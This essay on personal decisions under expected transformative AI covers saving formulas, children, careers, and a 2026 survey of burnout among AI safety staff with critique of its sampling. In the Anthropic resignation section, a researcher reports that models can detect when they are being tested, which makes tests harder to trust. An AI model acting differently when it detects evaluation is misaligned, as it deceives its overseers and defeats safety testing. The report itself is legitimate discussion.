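Economists have a simple way to work out how much a doubtful future should change a person's saving. Suppose someone earns all their income during their working life and will live on savings in a retirement of the same length. They save a share s of their income and spend the rest. Let p be the chance that the savings turn out to be useless. With logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing, their expected wellbeing is

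ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) ln(s)

Saving slightly more costs 1/(1 − s) in wellbeing now and gains (1 − p)/s later. The best share makes these equal:

s = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft on the EA Forum, proposes a rival rule that needs no algebra. Readers estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save, so someone who estimates 70% saves 70% of their usual amount.

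| Chance that savings are useless | Best share to save | Share under the forum's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% | 45% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.5% |

Hardly anyone saves half their income, because most retirements are shorter than the working life before them. If w is the length of retirement as a fraction of working life, the formula becomes s = w(1 − p)/(1 + w(1 − p)). Someone who would normally save 15% should then save 13.7% if p is 10%, 8.1% if it is 50% and 1.7% if it is 90%. The forum's rule gives 13.5%, 7.5% and 1.5%. The two methods therefore give nearly the same results at realistic levels of saving.

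A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% therefore has a reason to save slightly less, and one who puts it at 50% has a reason to cut their saving by almost half. Neither has a reason to stop saving. Under logarithmic utility, a retirement with nothing to spend is infinitely bad, so the formula gives zero saving only when p is 100%.

That last result depends on the person having nothing else to live on. If a state pension, an inheritance or a stock of shares will provide the equivalent of a fifth of lifetime income, and the periods are again equal, the best share to save falls from 40% when p is zero to 20% when p is 50%, and reaches zero when p is 80%. Kokotajlo's shares put him in roughly this position. Anyone who lives partly on wealth they already have also plans to own less each year. A 25-year-old with no savings who copies him is taking a much larger risk.

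Soares's choice also looks less extreme when p, the chance that he will never need his savings, covers the years until his retirement and not just those until 2036. If he puts the risk at 60% over the next decade and it stays as high after that, it comes to about 90% over 25 years. Someone who normally saves 15% should then save less than 2%, and an old Google account might already cover that. But the risk may not stay constant. Soares is campaigning for a treaty that would lower it, and the more likely he thinks a treaty is, the more he should save.

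### Abundance, high returns and lost jobs

Savings can also become useless because everybody is rich. Pujol (2026) points out in *Je n'épargne pas pour ma retraite* that when Elon Musk told people in January not to worry about retirement, his reason was the opposite of Soares's. It makes no difference to the calculation which of them is right. If someone sees a 30% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of such plenty that nobody needs savings, p is 50%.

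Whether people expect extinction or plenty affects what they should do with the money. Fear of extinction is a reason to see Patagonia now. People who expect plenty can put off the trip until it is cheaper, so the EA Forum draft advises them to donate the money now, while it can still make a difference.

Higher returns on capital are a reason for some people to save more, but not for everyone. The post *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* tells people in their thirties or younger that they will usually be better off spending a dollar today than after 2050. A commenter replied that $1,000 might grow to $1 million by 2040, when there would be better things to buy. Under logarithmic utility, the return doesn't affect how much to save. A tenfold return makes each saved dollar worth ten times as much, but the saver also needs a tenth as many dollars, and the two effects cancel exactly. Someone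 who mainly wants a secure old age should save less when returns are high, while someone who could make good use of a vast fortune should save more. So should a person with a pension, who can already get by and whose savings are closer to an investment. In the example above, with p at 50%, a tenfold return raises the best share to save from 20% to 32%. All this assumes that AI leaves property rights intact, which the same commenter thought very unclear.

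Possible job loss is a stronger reason to save. If AI takes someone's job early but money still matters, their retirement starts sooner and lasts longer. If they will have to live on their savings for twice as long as they worked, and p is 50%, the best share to save is 50%, the same as for someone with a retirement of normal length and no fear of AI. Thorstad and the people rushing to earn more are responding to the possibility of job loss. One of Annapurna's readers, who was also being more careful with money, wrote that even a person who is 80% sure of dying within two years should prepare to survive, since they would have decades left to live if they did.

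### How easily a saver can change course

People who avoid retirement accounts often say they want to keep their money within reach. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Jeff Kaufman argues that American accounts are less restrictive than they look. A worker with a Roth 401(k), which is funded from taxed income, can move the money to a similar personal account and withdraw their contributions without tax or penalty. After five years, they can also withdraw the growth early in several ways. In a bankruptcy, creditors usually can't take the first $1.5 million or so, and most means tests ignore that money. Some of this depends on the employer's consent, and the rules differ in other countries. Mowshowitz says that emptying an American account early usually means paying 10% of the money plus the tax due, and waiting about a week.

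Someone who saves and then learns that catastrophe is near can get most of the money back, but catching up after years of not saving is harder. If investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, someone who skips saving $5,000 a year for ten years ends up about $63,000 behind. To catch up over the next 25 years, they would have to save about $9,500 a year instead of $5,000. That would be expensive but possible for a well-paid engineer, and close to impossible for someone who had lost their job to AI in the meantime.

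Debt is harder to undo. Some people ask why anyone who expects the world to end doesn't borrow as much as possible. Mowshowitz advises against doing so, except for a mortgage. A loan due in 2033 helps only a borrower who is sure they won't be around to repay it. Anyone less sure has to start preparing to repay it now, and so gains little. Health can be even harder to recover. One of Price's interviewees was exercising less and taking more sleeping pills, despite worrying that the pills might contribute to dementia.

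Giving money away is also final, but people do it for a different reason. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* reports that Kaufman and Wise, who had given half their income since 2014, drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025. They believed that AI had opened a short period in which donations could do unusual good. The formula for p does not cover this, because they were not spending the money on themselves before it became worthless. They gave up some of their own security for an effect they valued more, and their decision would be a mistake if the donations achieved little, even if AI proved very dangerous.

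### Children

In *Mourning a life without AI*, the LessWrong writer Nikola Jurkovic describes looking at his only pair of winter boots and thinking he would probably never buy another. He also doesn't expect to raise a family. He puts the chance of superintelligence in his lifetime at about 85% and the chance of doom at about two thirds.

A commenter told Jurkovic that he should say he did not want a family, since he was more than 90% likely to be able to raise one if he tried. He replied that raising a child means getting them to 18, which he could not do if everyone died first. They then found that they disagreed mostly about how great the danger was. The commenter put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at roughly 1%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone within a century at 5%. Another participant complained that she should have said so at the start.

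She also pointed out that about half of all children used to die before they were 15, so if a 50% risk were a good reason not to have children, nobody before industrial times would have had them. But the two risks are spread differently. If each of six children independently has an even chance of surviving, the parents have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one grow up, whereas extinction would kill all six. Parents in the past also couldn't improve their children's odds by waiting a few years, but someone who expects the question of AI to be settled soon might be able to.

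In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise considers whether having children now is fair to them. She once thought it would be immoral for her to have children because of what they would cost. She now thinks it is better to live happily for five or ten years than never to be born, and her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans did not last much longer. Her argument depends on death being the worst outcome. She admits that she has not thought through futures in which people survive in misery, and advises anyone undecided to think about them more. One of Jurkovic's readers found it unethical to create a life that the parents fully expect to end early. Another said he would still have wanted to be born if his parents had known he would die at ten. A reader of Mowshowitz's advice had decided against children so that they would not die young, and said that career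 had played no part in the decision.

People whose work might affect the outcome also have to consider the time that children take. Mowshowitz tells nearly everyone to have children, and can think of only a few people for whom the answer is unclear. He argues that anyone can do only so much creative work in a day, and that other people take parents more seriously. Wise doubts that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive. She accepts both putting work first and having children knowing that work may suffer. She objects only to the idea that a field should treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. That norm would put pressure on people who want children, most of whom have no unusual part to play in AI safety.

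Having a child is irreversible, and not having one eventually becomes irreversible too. Someone who postpones the decision for three years at 28 gives up little and may learn whether short timelines were right. At 38, the same delay may mean never having a child, particularly for a woman, and freezing eggs helps but doesn't guarantee a birth. People who wait for AI's future to become clearer can also find the same reason to wait every year, so it helps to set a date by which they will decide anyway.

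Wise's own adjustments are small. Her family travels more, even when that means the children miss school, and does more things for fun. The children still go to the local public school, partly because the pandemic made her think they would be no happier if she took them out. She also doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who leaves them unprepared for a fairly normal future.

### University and work

Zershaaneh Qureshi writes that when an interviewer asked AI researchers what career advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea.

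The best argument for leaving university early is that two more years of study would take up 5% of a 40-year career, but half of a career that AI will end in four years. A student who expects the shorter career and has an offer of useful safety work has a serious reason to accept the offer. Without one, they would give up the degree to compete with many others for junior posts. A leave of absence, where the university allows one, removes most of the risk, since the student can return if the job disappoints or the predicted date passes. Someone who refuses to apply for leave because they are sure they won't need it is relying on much more confidence than the decision requires. The accounts here come from individuals and don't establish how many students have left university because of AI, or how many people have given up on having children.

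Established workers face similar choices. Mowshowitz tells people to consider AI when they choose a new job but not to leave their current one, because earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear mostly proved wrong. Resigning in protest is harder to reverse. Jacob Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before leaving Anthropic, and Soares suggested he consider organising his colleagues instead. Coxon resigned anyway, and his warning reached a very large audience. Soares later said he was "super glad that he ignored my advice".

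### Acting on one's beliefs

In the calculation, a 20% risk lowers the optimal saving rate only from 50% to 44%, so a worried person's bank statements should look much like anyone else's. Outsiders are therefore wrong when they treat an ordinary pension as proof that someone does not really fear AI, as they sometimes do. Mowshowitz warns against taking drastic steps to satisfy people who demand them as proof of sincerity. He adds that the same people may conclude from everyone's normal behaviour that they can ignore the danger, which is equally mistaken.

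Kaufman accepts that his behaviour looks inconsistent. In *Personal AI Planning*, he writes that he expects serious changes within two to five years and takes this into account at work, where he builds systems to detect new pathogens. Outside work, he books dance gigs a year ahead, saves for retirement and raises his children for "the world of the recent past". Much of this is sensible if planning for a normal future requires little sacrifice and there are few useful ways to prepare for a strange one.

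People who have stopped saving can defend themselves on the same grounds. Kokotajlo reasoned that the next few years were already so uncertain that it made little sense to save for a time decades away. If he is right about the odds and has other money, his conclusion follows, and it would be odd to warn the public of a probable catastrophe while preparing for a comfortable old age. Critics who call such people reckless usually dispute their estimate, not what they infer from it. Henry worried more that people would regret doing too little. He told Price that many would look back on the next two years as the time when they could have made a difference, and wonder why they hadn't left their jobs to try.

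However, consistency doesn't show that the estimate is right. Thorstad told Price that very clever, like-minded people in the Bay Area live and work together and read the same forums, and that it is hard to give up an extreme view of AI once immersed in it. A drastic decision can make this harder because, as Mowshowitz warns, people struggle to admit a mistake when the consequences of admitting it seem too dire. Someone who has spent their savings would have to accept both that they were wrong and that they will be poor in old age. People can protect themselves a little by writing down, before they decide, what they expect to happen and by what year they will start saving again if it hasn't.

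## The 2026 survey of burnout and reports of stress among AI safety staff

Someone can pay into a pension, raise children and still be unable to stop thinking about AI in the evening. Until 2026, most of the evidence on how common this is came from personal accounts. That year, Spencer Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking surveyed people who work on existential risk, factory farming and other large problems, and Greenberg discussed the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June. In August, members of the EA Forum argued about whether the work itself causes burnout. In September, the Financial Times reported that employees of the British government's AI testing institute had taken mental health leave.

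### What respondents said

Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years, according to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours. Respondents chose from a list the psychological challenges they faced in their work, and the median respondent chose six.

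The most common difficulty was switching off from work, at 68%. Imposter syndrome, which Greenberg describes as a secret fear that you aren't good enough or that you got your job by mistake, came next at 60%. Burnout followed at 59%, then guilt at 56% and anxiety or worry about their work at 54%. Fewer people reported loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), interpersonal difficulties (28%) or fear of death (22%). Of the respondents, 52% thought their difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

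Yet very few respondents seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, was surprised by this because so many had thought about leaving. She wondered whether the anxiety and depression questionnaires had missed whatever makes the work hard. Greenberg replied that the two disorders are particular patterns of mind, and that people can struggle a lot without having either. The survey may also have missed people with severe depression because they had stopped working or had no energy to answer it.

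Greenberg uses "burnout" for anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. The 59% had "some experience" of it, which for some may have been years earlier. Fewer people would meet the World Health Organization's stricter definition.

The figure for switching off from work comes closest to measuring absorption, since a person who thinks about work all evening has less attention left for anyone else. But it covers both researchers who lie awake thinking about extinction and managers who keep checking their email, a problem that lawyers and head teachers would also recognise.

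### Who answered

Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation to take a survey "about the psychological challenges" of working on high-impact problems. The survey took about five minutes, or 10 to 15 with the optional sections. People without such challenges had little reason to start it, and even less reason to answer the optional questions.

Self-selection could distort the results a great deal. Suppose 30% of the people in these fields have experienced burnout, and they are 3.4 times as likely as their colleagues to fill in the survey. Burnout would then appear in 59% of responses, which is what the survey found. If burnt-out people are half as likely as their colleagues to respond, because they are tired of anything to do with work, the true figure would be 74%. Nobody knows which is closer, though a survey with this title seems more likely to attract people who are struggling.

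Chance also matters, though less than this. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, a summary of the episode, gives the number of respondents as about 80. Even if Greenberg's team had picked 80 people at random, the 68% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The four challenges between 54% and 60% could easily rank in a different order in another sample.

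Besides AI, the invitation covered climate change, global health, animal welfare, and biological and nuclear safety, and it welcomed people who had left such work. An overall percentage therefore can't show how AI safety staff are doing. For example, the 22% who fear death may come mostly from the AI and biosecurity staff, since factory farming doesn't threaten the lives of the people who campaign against it. If those staff made up half the sample and nobody else ticked the box, the rate among them would be 44%.

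The survey's biggest weakness is that it has no comparison group. The median of six challenges depends partly on how many the list contained. Greenberg's team would need to give the same list to people in other demanding jobs to tell whether six is unusually high.

Earlier surveys help only a little. Respondents to the much larger 2022 EA Survey gave more positive answers about mental health, but these don't necessarily contradict Greenberg's results. Most of those respondents presumably did not work on these problems for a living, and a person can value the meaning and friends they find in a movement and still sleep badly because of a job in it.

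*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel…* reports on a smaller survey of current and aspiring AI safety workers in Australia and New Zealand. Its organiser was mainly interested in what held back their careers, and he warns that he is not a trained social scientist and that there will be errors. About two thirds of respondents said they were often or sometimes lonely, twice the rate in Greenberg's survey. Living far from the field's main offices may partly explain the higher rate, but so may the inclusion of people who were only sometimes lonely, since most people sometimes are.

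### An estimate of lost work

In August 2026 an EA Forum member who works in AI safety, and is anxious about it, used Greenberg's results to argue that the field has a large and neglected problem. The writer asked Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 for a rough estimate of how much work the field loses to poor mental health. The estimate was 6–7% of total output, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 3% and 13%. The writer had only skimmed the model's report but thought the conclusion reasonable, and guessed that the real loss was larger.

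This estimate and its range are guesses, because nobody has measured the output of AI safety researchers with and without burnout. A simple calculation gives the same answer. If the 52% who reported at least moderate harm to their effectiveness each lose an eighth of their output, the total loss is 6.5%. The total is about 3% if they each lose 6%, and 13% if they each lose a quarter. The result depends almost entirely on how much output people lose to "moderate" harm, which the survey didn't measure. It also assumes that a self-selected sample represents the whole field.

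A commenter raised a more basic difficulty. People worry about AI because they think the stakes are enormous, and for the same reason they leave other careers and work hard on the problem. Suppose someone quits a bank for AI safety out of fear and then does 93% of the work she could do if she were calm. The field gets 7% less work from her than it would if she were calm, but without the fear she might have stayed at the bank. The commenter still thought the distress was worth treating, and not only for the sake of output.

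### The comparison with academia

Others doubted that the distress had much to do with AI. A forum member writing as zsolt kelly bene suspected that AI safety had become just another high-pressure profession, with long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers. The commenter called the idea that people suffer because they are confronting the end of the world "surely partly true, but it's also flattering", which is a reason for the people concerned to distrust it. To test the idea, the commenter used an AI chatbot to collect figures on PhD students and postdoctoral researchers.

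| | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 39% in one source and 17% in another had symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 27% in one source and 24% in another had symptoms of depression |
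| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

The academic figures come from sources of very different sizes, including surveys by the journal Nature of 6,320 PhD students and about 7,600 postdocs, a pooled analysis of 15,626 PhD students, and studies of 302 students in Australia and 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin. The Berlin researchers answered during the pandemic, when many other people were lonely too.

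Few of the rows compare answers to equivalent questions. Someone can rank work–life balance among their top five concerns and still switch off easily after work. Ticking "imposter syndrome" on a list is also easier than reporting frequent imposter thoughts. In the last row, the academics had considered leaving, whereas some of Greenberg's respondents had only considered working less, so the academics may well have been the unhappier group.

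The figures for anxiety and depression suggest the same thing. The 54% in Greenberg's survey reported worry, so the right comparison for the academics' symptoms is the small number of his respondents who seemed to have a disorder. If "very few" means fewer than one in ten, his respondents were doing better than the PhD students in the pooled analysis, 17% of whom had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. Different questionnaires and cut-offs could explain some of this difference, as they may explain the gap between the 17% and the 39% within academia.

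Young people in an ordinary, competitive profession can report rates of about 60%, so the survey's rates need not be due to anything extraordinary about AI safety work, though many readers probably inferred that they were. These numbers can't establish that the two groups suffer equally.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same table. The commenter argued that academia makes people miserable because it pays badly, trains far more PhDs than it can employ and offers little job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded, the commenter reasoned, so if its staff are as anxious and lonely as academics, something else must be harming them, and constant contact with catastrophic risk is an obvious candidate. The commenter also considered universities a poor place to look for remedies because they have known about their problem for decades without solving it.

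The argument holds if AI safety lacks the pressures of an academic career. In reply, zsolt kelly bene said that many people in the field do face them.

### Short fellowships and insecure jobs

Many people enter AI safety through a fellowship, a training post that usually lasts nine weeks to five months. When it ends, they apply for an extension, a grant, another fellowship or a job, so they tend to be less certain than postdocs about where next year's salary will come from.

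One estimate put the number of full-time staff at self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025, though this may be a few thousand too low. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, plus about 300 other places. As zsolt kelly bene acknowledges, the number of jobs at one moment differs from the number of places over a year. For a rough comparison, if the average research fellowship lasts three months, 500 to 625 people would hold one at any time. They would make up about a third of all fellows and staff if there are 1,100 jobs, but only about one in eight if there are 4,000.

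In a dataset of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. Some of the others may have moved between grants and short contracts, which the dataset wouldn't count.

The training programme MATS keeps about three quarters of its fellows on for an extension of 6 to 12 months. It also followed one group of 18 people who had completed an extension. Five months later, a third were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes, about 17% worked at established organisations and 17% (three people) were unemployed. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to there being fewer safety jobs than interested researchers. With a sample this small, the true unemployment rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 41%.

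MATS also interviewed hiring managers and funders in late 2025 and found that safety organisations mostly wanted senior people who could work with little supervision, while AI companies filled many posts from within. This makes it especially hard for beginners to enter the field. About 80% of MATS alumni remain in AI safety, which zsolt kelly bene takes as a sign that people circulate among temporary positions, but it could equally mean that most of them found lasting jobs.

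The reply therefore refutes the claim that AI safety has escaped academia's job insecurity, since a well-funded field can still offer its young staff only short contracts. It is much weaker as an explanation of Greenberg's results, because nobody has shown that the people who reported burnout were the ones on short contracts. The commenter does not claim otherwise, and accepts that existential risk may contribute a lot.

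### Leave at the AI Security Institute and a resignation at Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced AI models for the British government. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of its employees had taken leave for mental health difficulties or received professional counselling. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to intensive testing before new releases and to how quickly the technology was spreading and improving, according to an account of the report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The Financial Times also described growing strain among researchers who develop AI.

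Four sources make it likely that the leave happened, but "several" people isn't enough information to calculate a rate. If one employee in fifty takes leave for stress in an ordinary year, an employer with 200 staff will have about four cases. The reasons the sources gave are also hard to separate. A tester is busiest just before a release, which is also when she learns what the new model can do. If she goes on leave a week later, she may not know whether the cause was exhaustion or fear.

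Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic two weeks earlier was a different kind of departure. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also found tests of the models harder to trust because the models can detect when someone is testing them.

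These are reasons for thinking a job is wrong, and a well-rested person could have acted on them. Counting Coxon as a case of burnout would treat his argument as a symptom. He did tell the BBC that people still at Anthropic were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He had worked with some of them, so his account is some evidence, but he was also trying to persuade the public that the danger is real. Fear also differs from burnout, since frightened people can still be fully able to do their jobs and exhausted people may no longer feel afraid.

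### Workload, insecurity and the subject itself

Three explanations for the strain have come up in this debate: people work too much, their jobs are insecure, or the subject is hard to live with. If workload is the cause, strain should rise with hours worked and ease after a holiday or a model release. If job insecurity is the cause, a permanent contract should help a great deal, even if the employee's view of AI doesn't change. If the subject is the cause, people with secure jobs and ordinary hours should suffer too, and more so when their timelines get shorter.

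Workload includes the hours people choose to work. In the podcast, Greenberg suggests that people in a community that admires dedication may compete to work the hardest, past the point where anyone really admires it. Rodriguez recognised this in herself. She had believed she found it hard to rest purely because of the good her work might do, but on reflection she also wanted her manager and peers to think she worked hard. Bankers overwork for the same reason, though they would find it harder to believe they were doing it to save lives.

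Poor management can wear people down without adding to their working hours. A university organiser who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area office used by many AI safety organisations, heard that some senior people left expectations unclear and forgot anything that wasn't urgent. The organiser wondered whether a field built around emergencies rewards people for responding well to them and neglects steady, boring follow-through. If a junior researcher is stressed because she has spent a week trying to guess what her manager wants, a better manager could fix that, whatever happens with AI.

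The same organiser described a case that fits none of the three explanations neatly. A resident arrived with good connections and a plan to change their life to work on AI safety, but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. Working hours alone did not seem to explain the burnout. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life. Colleagues discussed AI over lunch, housemates worked on it, and the evening events were about it. A senior programme manager suggested that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because it is harder to justify stepping away when the stakes are moral. Home and work overlapped in a similar way at Leverage Research, which had hardly any interest in AI, so the living arrangements may matter as much as the topic.

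The best evidence that the subject itself can hurt people comes from clinical work. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov, describes people under invented names. "Bella" learns that nobody knows for sure how to align AGI, or whether it is one year away or five, and the uncertainty makes her more anxious. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, so she feels that even a therapist can't understand her. "Chang", who studies the inner workings of models at an AI laboratory, checks what well-known safety people are posting on Twitter and spends his free time on LessWrong and AI podcasts. He has a paperclip tattoo, a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

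Bella's fear that a machine will kill her could hardly arise from working in accountancy. Relief from it doesn't depend on having a permanent contract, and people who don't work in AI safety can have the same fear. Chang's case is closer to absorption as this literature usually describes it, because AI safety has taken over his free time and become part of his identity. He might not call himself unhappy. Rodriguez felt a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, and therapists who treat people in the field told her this is common. Greenberg thinks special knowledge about the fate of the world is attractive in any area because it offers people a purpose and a community.

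But Ivanov introduces Bella as an anxious person before she hears about AI. Greenberg, too, has been a worrier all his life and used to find it hard to enjoy a weekend. The field may attract people who look for what could go wrong, in which case some of them would have reported anxiety in any profession. A survey conducted only once, after people have joined, can't rule out this fourth explanation.

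The causes also combine. A researcher on a four-month grant who expects AGI within two years may work tonight both because she needs to apply for her next grant and because she believes time is running out for everyone. A permanent job would remove only the first reason. Someone who feels responsible for the outcome might then fill the freed hours with more work. A person afraid of losing their place in the field may also feel unable to tell anyone they are struggling.

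Greenberg's data could partly test whether the subject of AI safety work causes distress, because his respondents included people who work on animal welfare. Animal welfare staff share much of the culture of effective altruism, and presumably many of its short contracts, but they don't expect the problem they work on to kill them. If AI staff were much more distressed, that would be evidence that the subject is a cause. With 40 people in each group, however, the two rates would have to differ by about 22 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A survey of a few hundred people would be a better test, particularly if it also asked about their hours, contracts and timelines, and about how they had felt before they joined.

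It would also have to reach people who have not yet joined. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November 2026, makataomu (2026) described trying to enter the field from a region with little access to AI safety networks. Makataomu had struggled for many years with depressive feelings, low self-esteem and suicidal thoughts, and had repeatedly mistaken them for a lack of discipline or productivity. Neither Constellation's lunches nor a heavy workload at a safety institute can explain these struggles. A forum member in Philadelphia had found in August that being far from the centre brings its own difficulty, because hardly anyone nearby understands why a person would worry about AI.

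AI did affect what makataomu did about it. Makataomu delayed the post for about six months, partly because timelines seemed short and it wasn't clear that anyone would benefit from reading it. The same reasoning can lead someone to put off seeing a doctor, since treatment takes months and the benefits come over years. By November makataomu still expected AGI soon, but had decided that people can improve their lives fairly quickly, and wished that someone had published such a post a year earlier.

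## The 2026 advice on how much fear is useful

Greenberg and Rodriguez spent most of their June conversation on what people under this kind of strain can do about it. Rodriguez said that she worries more than she should about many everyday things, but that problems like AI risk probably deserve more worry than anyone gives them. She asked how much anxiety would be proportionate to the size of the issue.

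Greenberg asked what fear does for the person who feels it, and never named a right amount. Most of his advice follows from that question. If fear is meant to help someone act, the right amount is however much helps them do so.

### When the evidence is frightening

CBT therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for a frightening thought. Greenberg's example is someone whose friend hasn't texted back. The client identifies the thought behind the worry, that the friend no longer likes them, and lists the evidence for and against it. The client often feels better because the thought was exaggerated.

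Going through the evidence again with a therapist works badly for someone who has studied AI risk for years. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, she will probably arrive at 20% again, and she may decide, like Ivanov's client Bella, that the therapist doesn't understand her. Greenberg calls the exercise "actually really unhelpful" in such cases in the 80,000 Hours transcript.

He assumes that his listeners have already thought hard about the evidence. Some people have only picked up a number from their friends, and they would do well to check it, though an informed sceptic would help more with that than a therapist. The exercise can still work on other beliefs. A therapist needs no opinion about AI to help a client who thinks "AI may kill everyone" examine the separate belief "I am a bad person if I take Sunday off".

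Cancer survivors also live with a realistic fear, that their disease will return. In a trial published in 2017, Phyllis Butow and colleagues randomly assigned 222 survivors to relaxation training or to a therapy called ConquerFear, which taught them to move their attention away from worries, accept uncertainty, check for symptoms at sensible intervals and pursue what they valued. Fear fell further in the ConquerFear group. This is good evidence that people can become less afraid of a real danger without deciding that it is small. However, these patients had finished treatment and could turn to other things, while an AI safety researcher has to think about the danger all day.

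### Alarm and the dial

Hypervigilance is a lasting state of alarm in which a person keeps scanning for threats. Greenberg describes it as preparation for drastic action, useful in an emergency but bad for body and mind, including digestion, when it never stops. He adds that strong emotions normally come in waves. A few days after a death, a grieving person may eat breakfast without thinking about the loss, then be overcome with sadness in the afternoon. Nobody could function while feeling the worst of their grief every minute, and he thinks the same is true of fear.

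People have also worked under comparable threats. Greenberg's grandfather had good reason to believe the Nazis might take over the world, and he went to fight them. Greenberg says a warrior defending his whole community is more likely to lose if he goes into battle terrified. Battles are usually short, so these analogies apply less well to someone who spends ten years at a desk facing an uncertain danger, although that is also far too long to stay alarmed.

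Rodriguez was still drawn to the idea that constant fear is the correct response, and she believed fear and guilt made her work as hard as she wanted to. Greenberg then gave her a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, who helped to popularise CBT. If a dial controlled how much fear she felt, would she leave it where it was or turn it down to zero? Burns had noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they suspected their therapists wanted them to feel no fear at all. Rodriguez answered that she would turn the dial much closer to zero, but not all the way.

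The dial lets people admit that they want some fear, but their answer is only a guess about what would help. Someone who has always worked in alarm has never seen how much they can do without it, and at 24 Alterman might well have turned his dial up.

Greenberg asks the same question about guilt. He compares guilt to a smoke detector, which goes off when a person seems to have broken a moral standard. The person can then check whether they really have, for example by asking whether morality requires everyone in their position to work 80 hours a week. One respondent to his survey wrote that because the world's needs are effectively unlimited, "I did enough today" almost never arrives. A person held to that standard would feel guilty every evening, whatever they had done. Someone who accepts Singer's strict principle may reply that this guilt is warranted, and no psychological method can settle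 that disagreement.

### An equation for value produced

In Greenberg and Stevenson, in *The 12 Levers*, is a formula that Greenberg says he has to keep relearning.

value produced = time × efficiency × importance

Time is the number of hours worked, efficiency is the output per hour, and importance is how much each unit of output matters by the person's own values. Greenberg (2016) had already argued ten years earlier that efficiency matters as much as hours. Suppose a researcher normally works 40 hours a week:

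| | Hours | Output per hour | Value per unit | Value produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual week | 40 | 10 | 1 | 400 |
| Longer hours, but tired | 60 | 6 | 1 | 360 |
| Usual hours on a better project | 40 | 10 | 1.5 | 600 |

She gains from working 50% longer only if her output per hour stays above 6.7, two thirds of its usual level. Choosing a better project helps her far more.

The equation is true almost by definition, so it can't show that long hours are a mistake. Whether they are depends on how quickly people tire. The economist John Pencavel examined records of British munitions workers in the First World War and reported in 2014 that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week. Beyond that it rose more slowly, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56. If research is similar, the tired researcher's extra hours add little to her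 total output but don't reduce it, so the table understates their value. But research is very different from making shells, and a tired researcher can also make mistakes that waste her colleagues' time.

Greenberg makes an exception for people who work too little, for whom more hours may be the obvious improvement. For everyone else, importance is often the factor with the most room to improve, since a week has only 168 hours but one project can matter many times more than another. Importance is also the hardest factor to estimate. The equation covers a single period, so anyone using it to plan a year has to account for the weeks they might lose to burnout.

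### News and rest

Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and on many days he doesn't want to read even that. People who work on AI need more, so he tells them to choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He compares this to keeping all one's tasks on a single list, which lets someone who trusts the list stop going over the tasks in their head. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, a frightening article only reminds the reader of a danger they already knew about.

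Reading every alarming post does not harden a person the way exposure therapy does. Greenberg overcame severe social anxiety through exposure therapy. His therapist first had him ask strangers in a bar for the time, and he worked up to asking men he didn't know for a hug. He expected someone to punch him, but nobody reacted badly. A friend of his flies regularly and is still terrified, because he checks the weather constantly and boards only when it is perfect, so he never learns that flying is safe without the checking. Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe and AI may not be, but reading every update does nothing to make AI safer.

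Experiments on related habits support limits of this kind. Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn (2015) asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another, and they reported less stress in the restricted week. Thomas Borkovec and colleagues (1983) had chronic worriers postpone their worries to a fixed half-hour each day, and this group came to spend less of the day worrying than an untreated group. Neither experiment involved news about a possible catastrophe. The number of stories to read and the 97% come from Greenberg's own experience.

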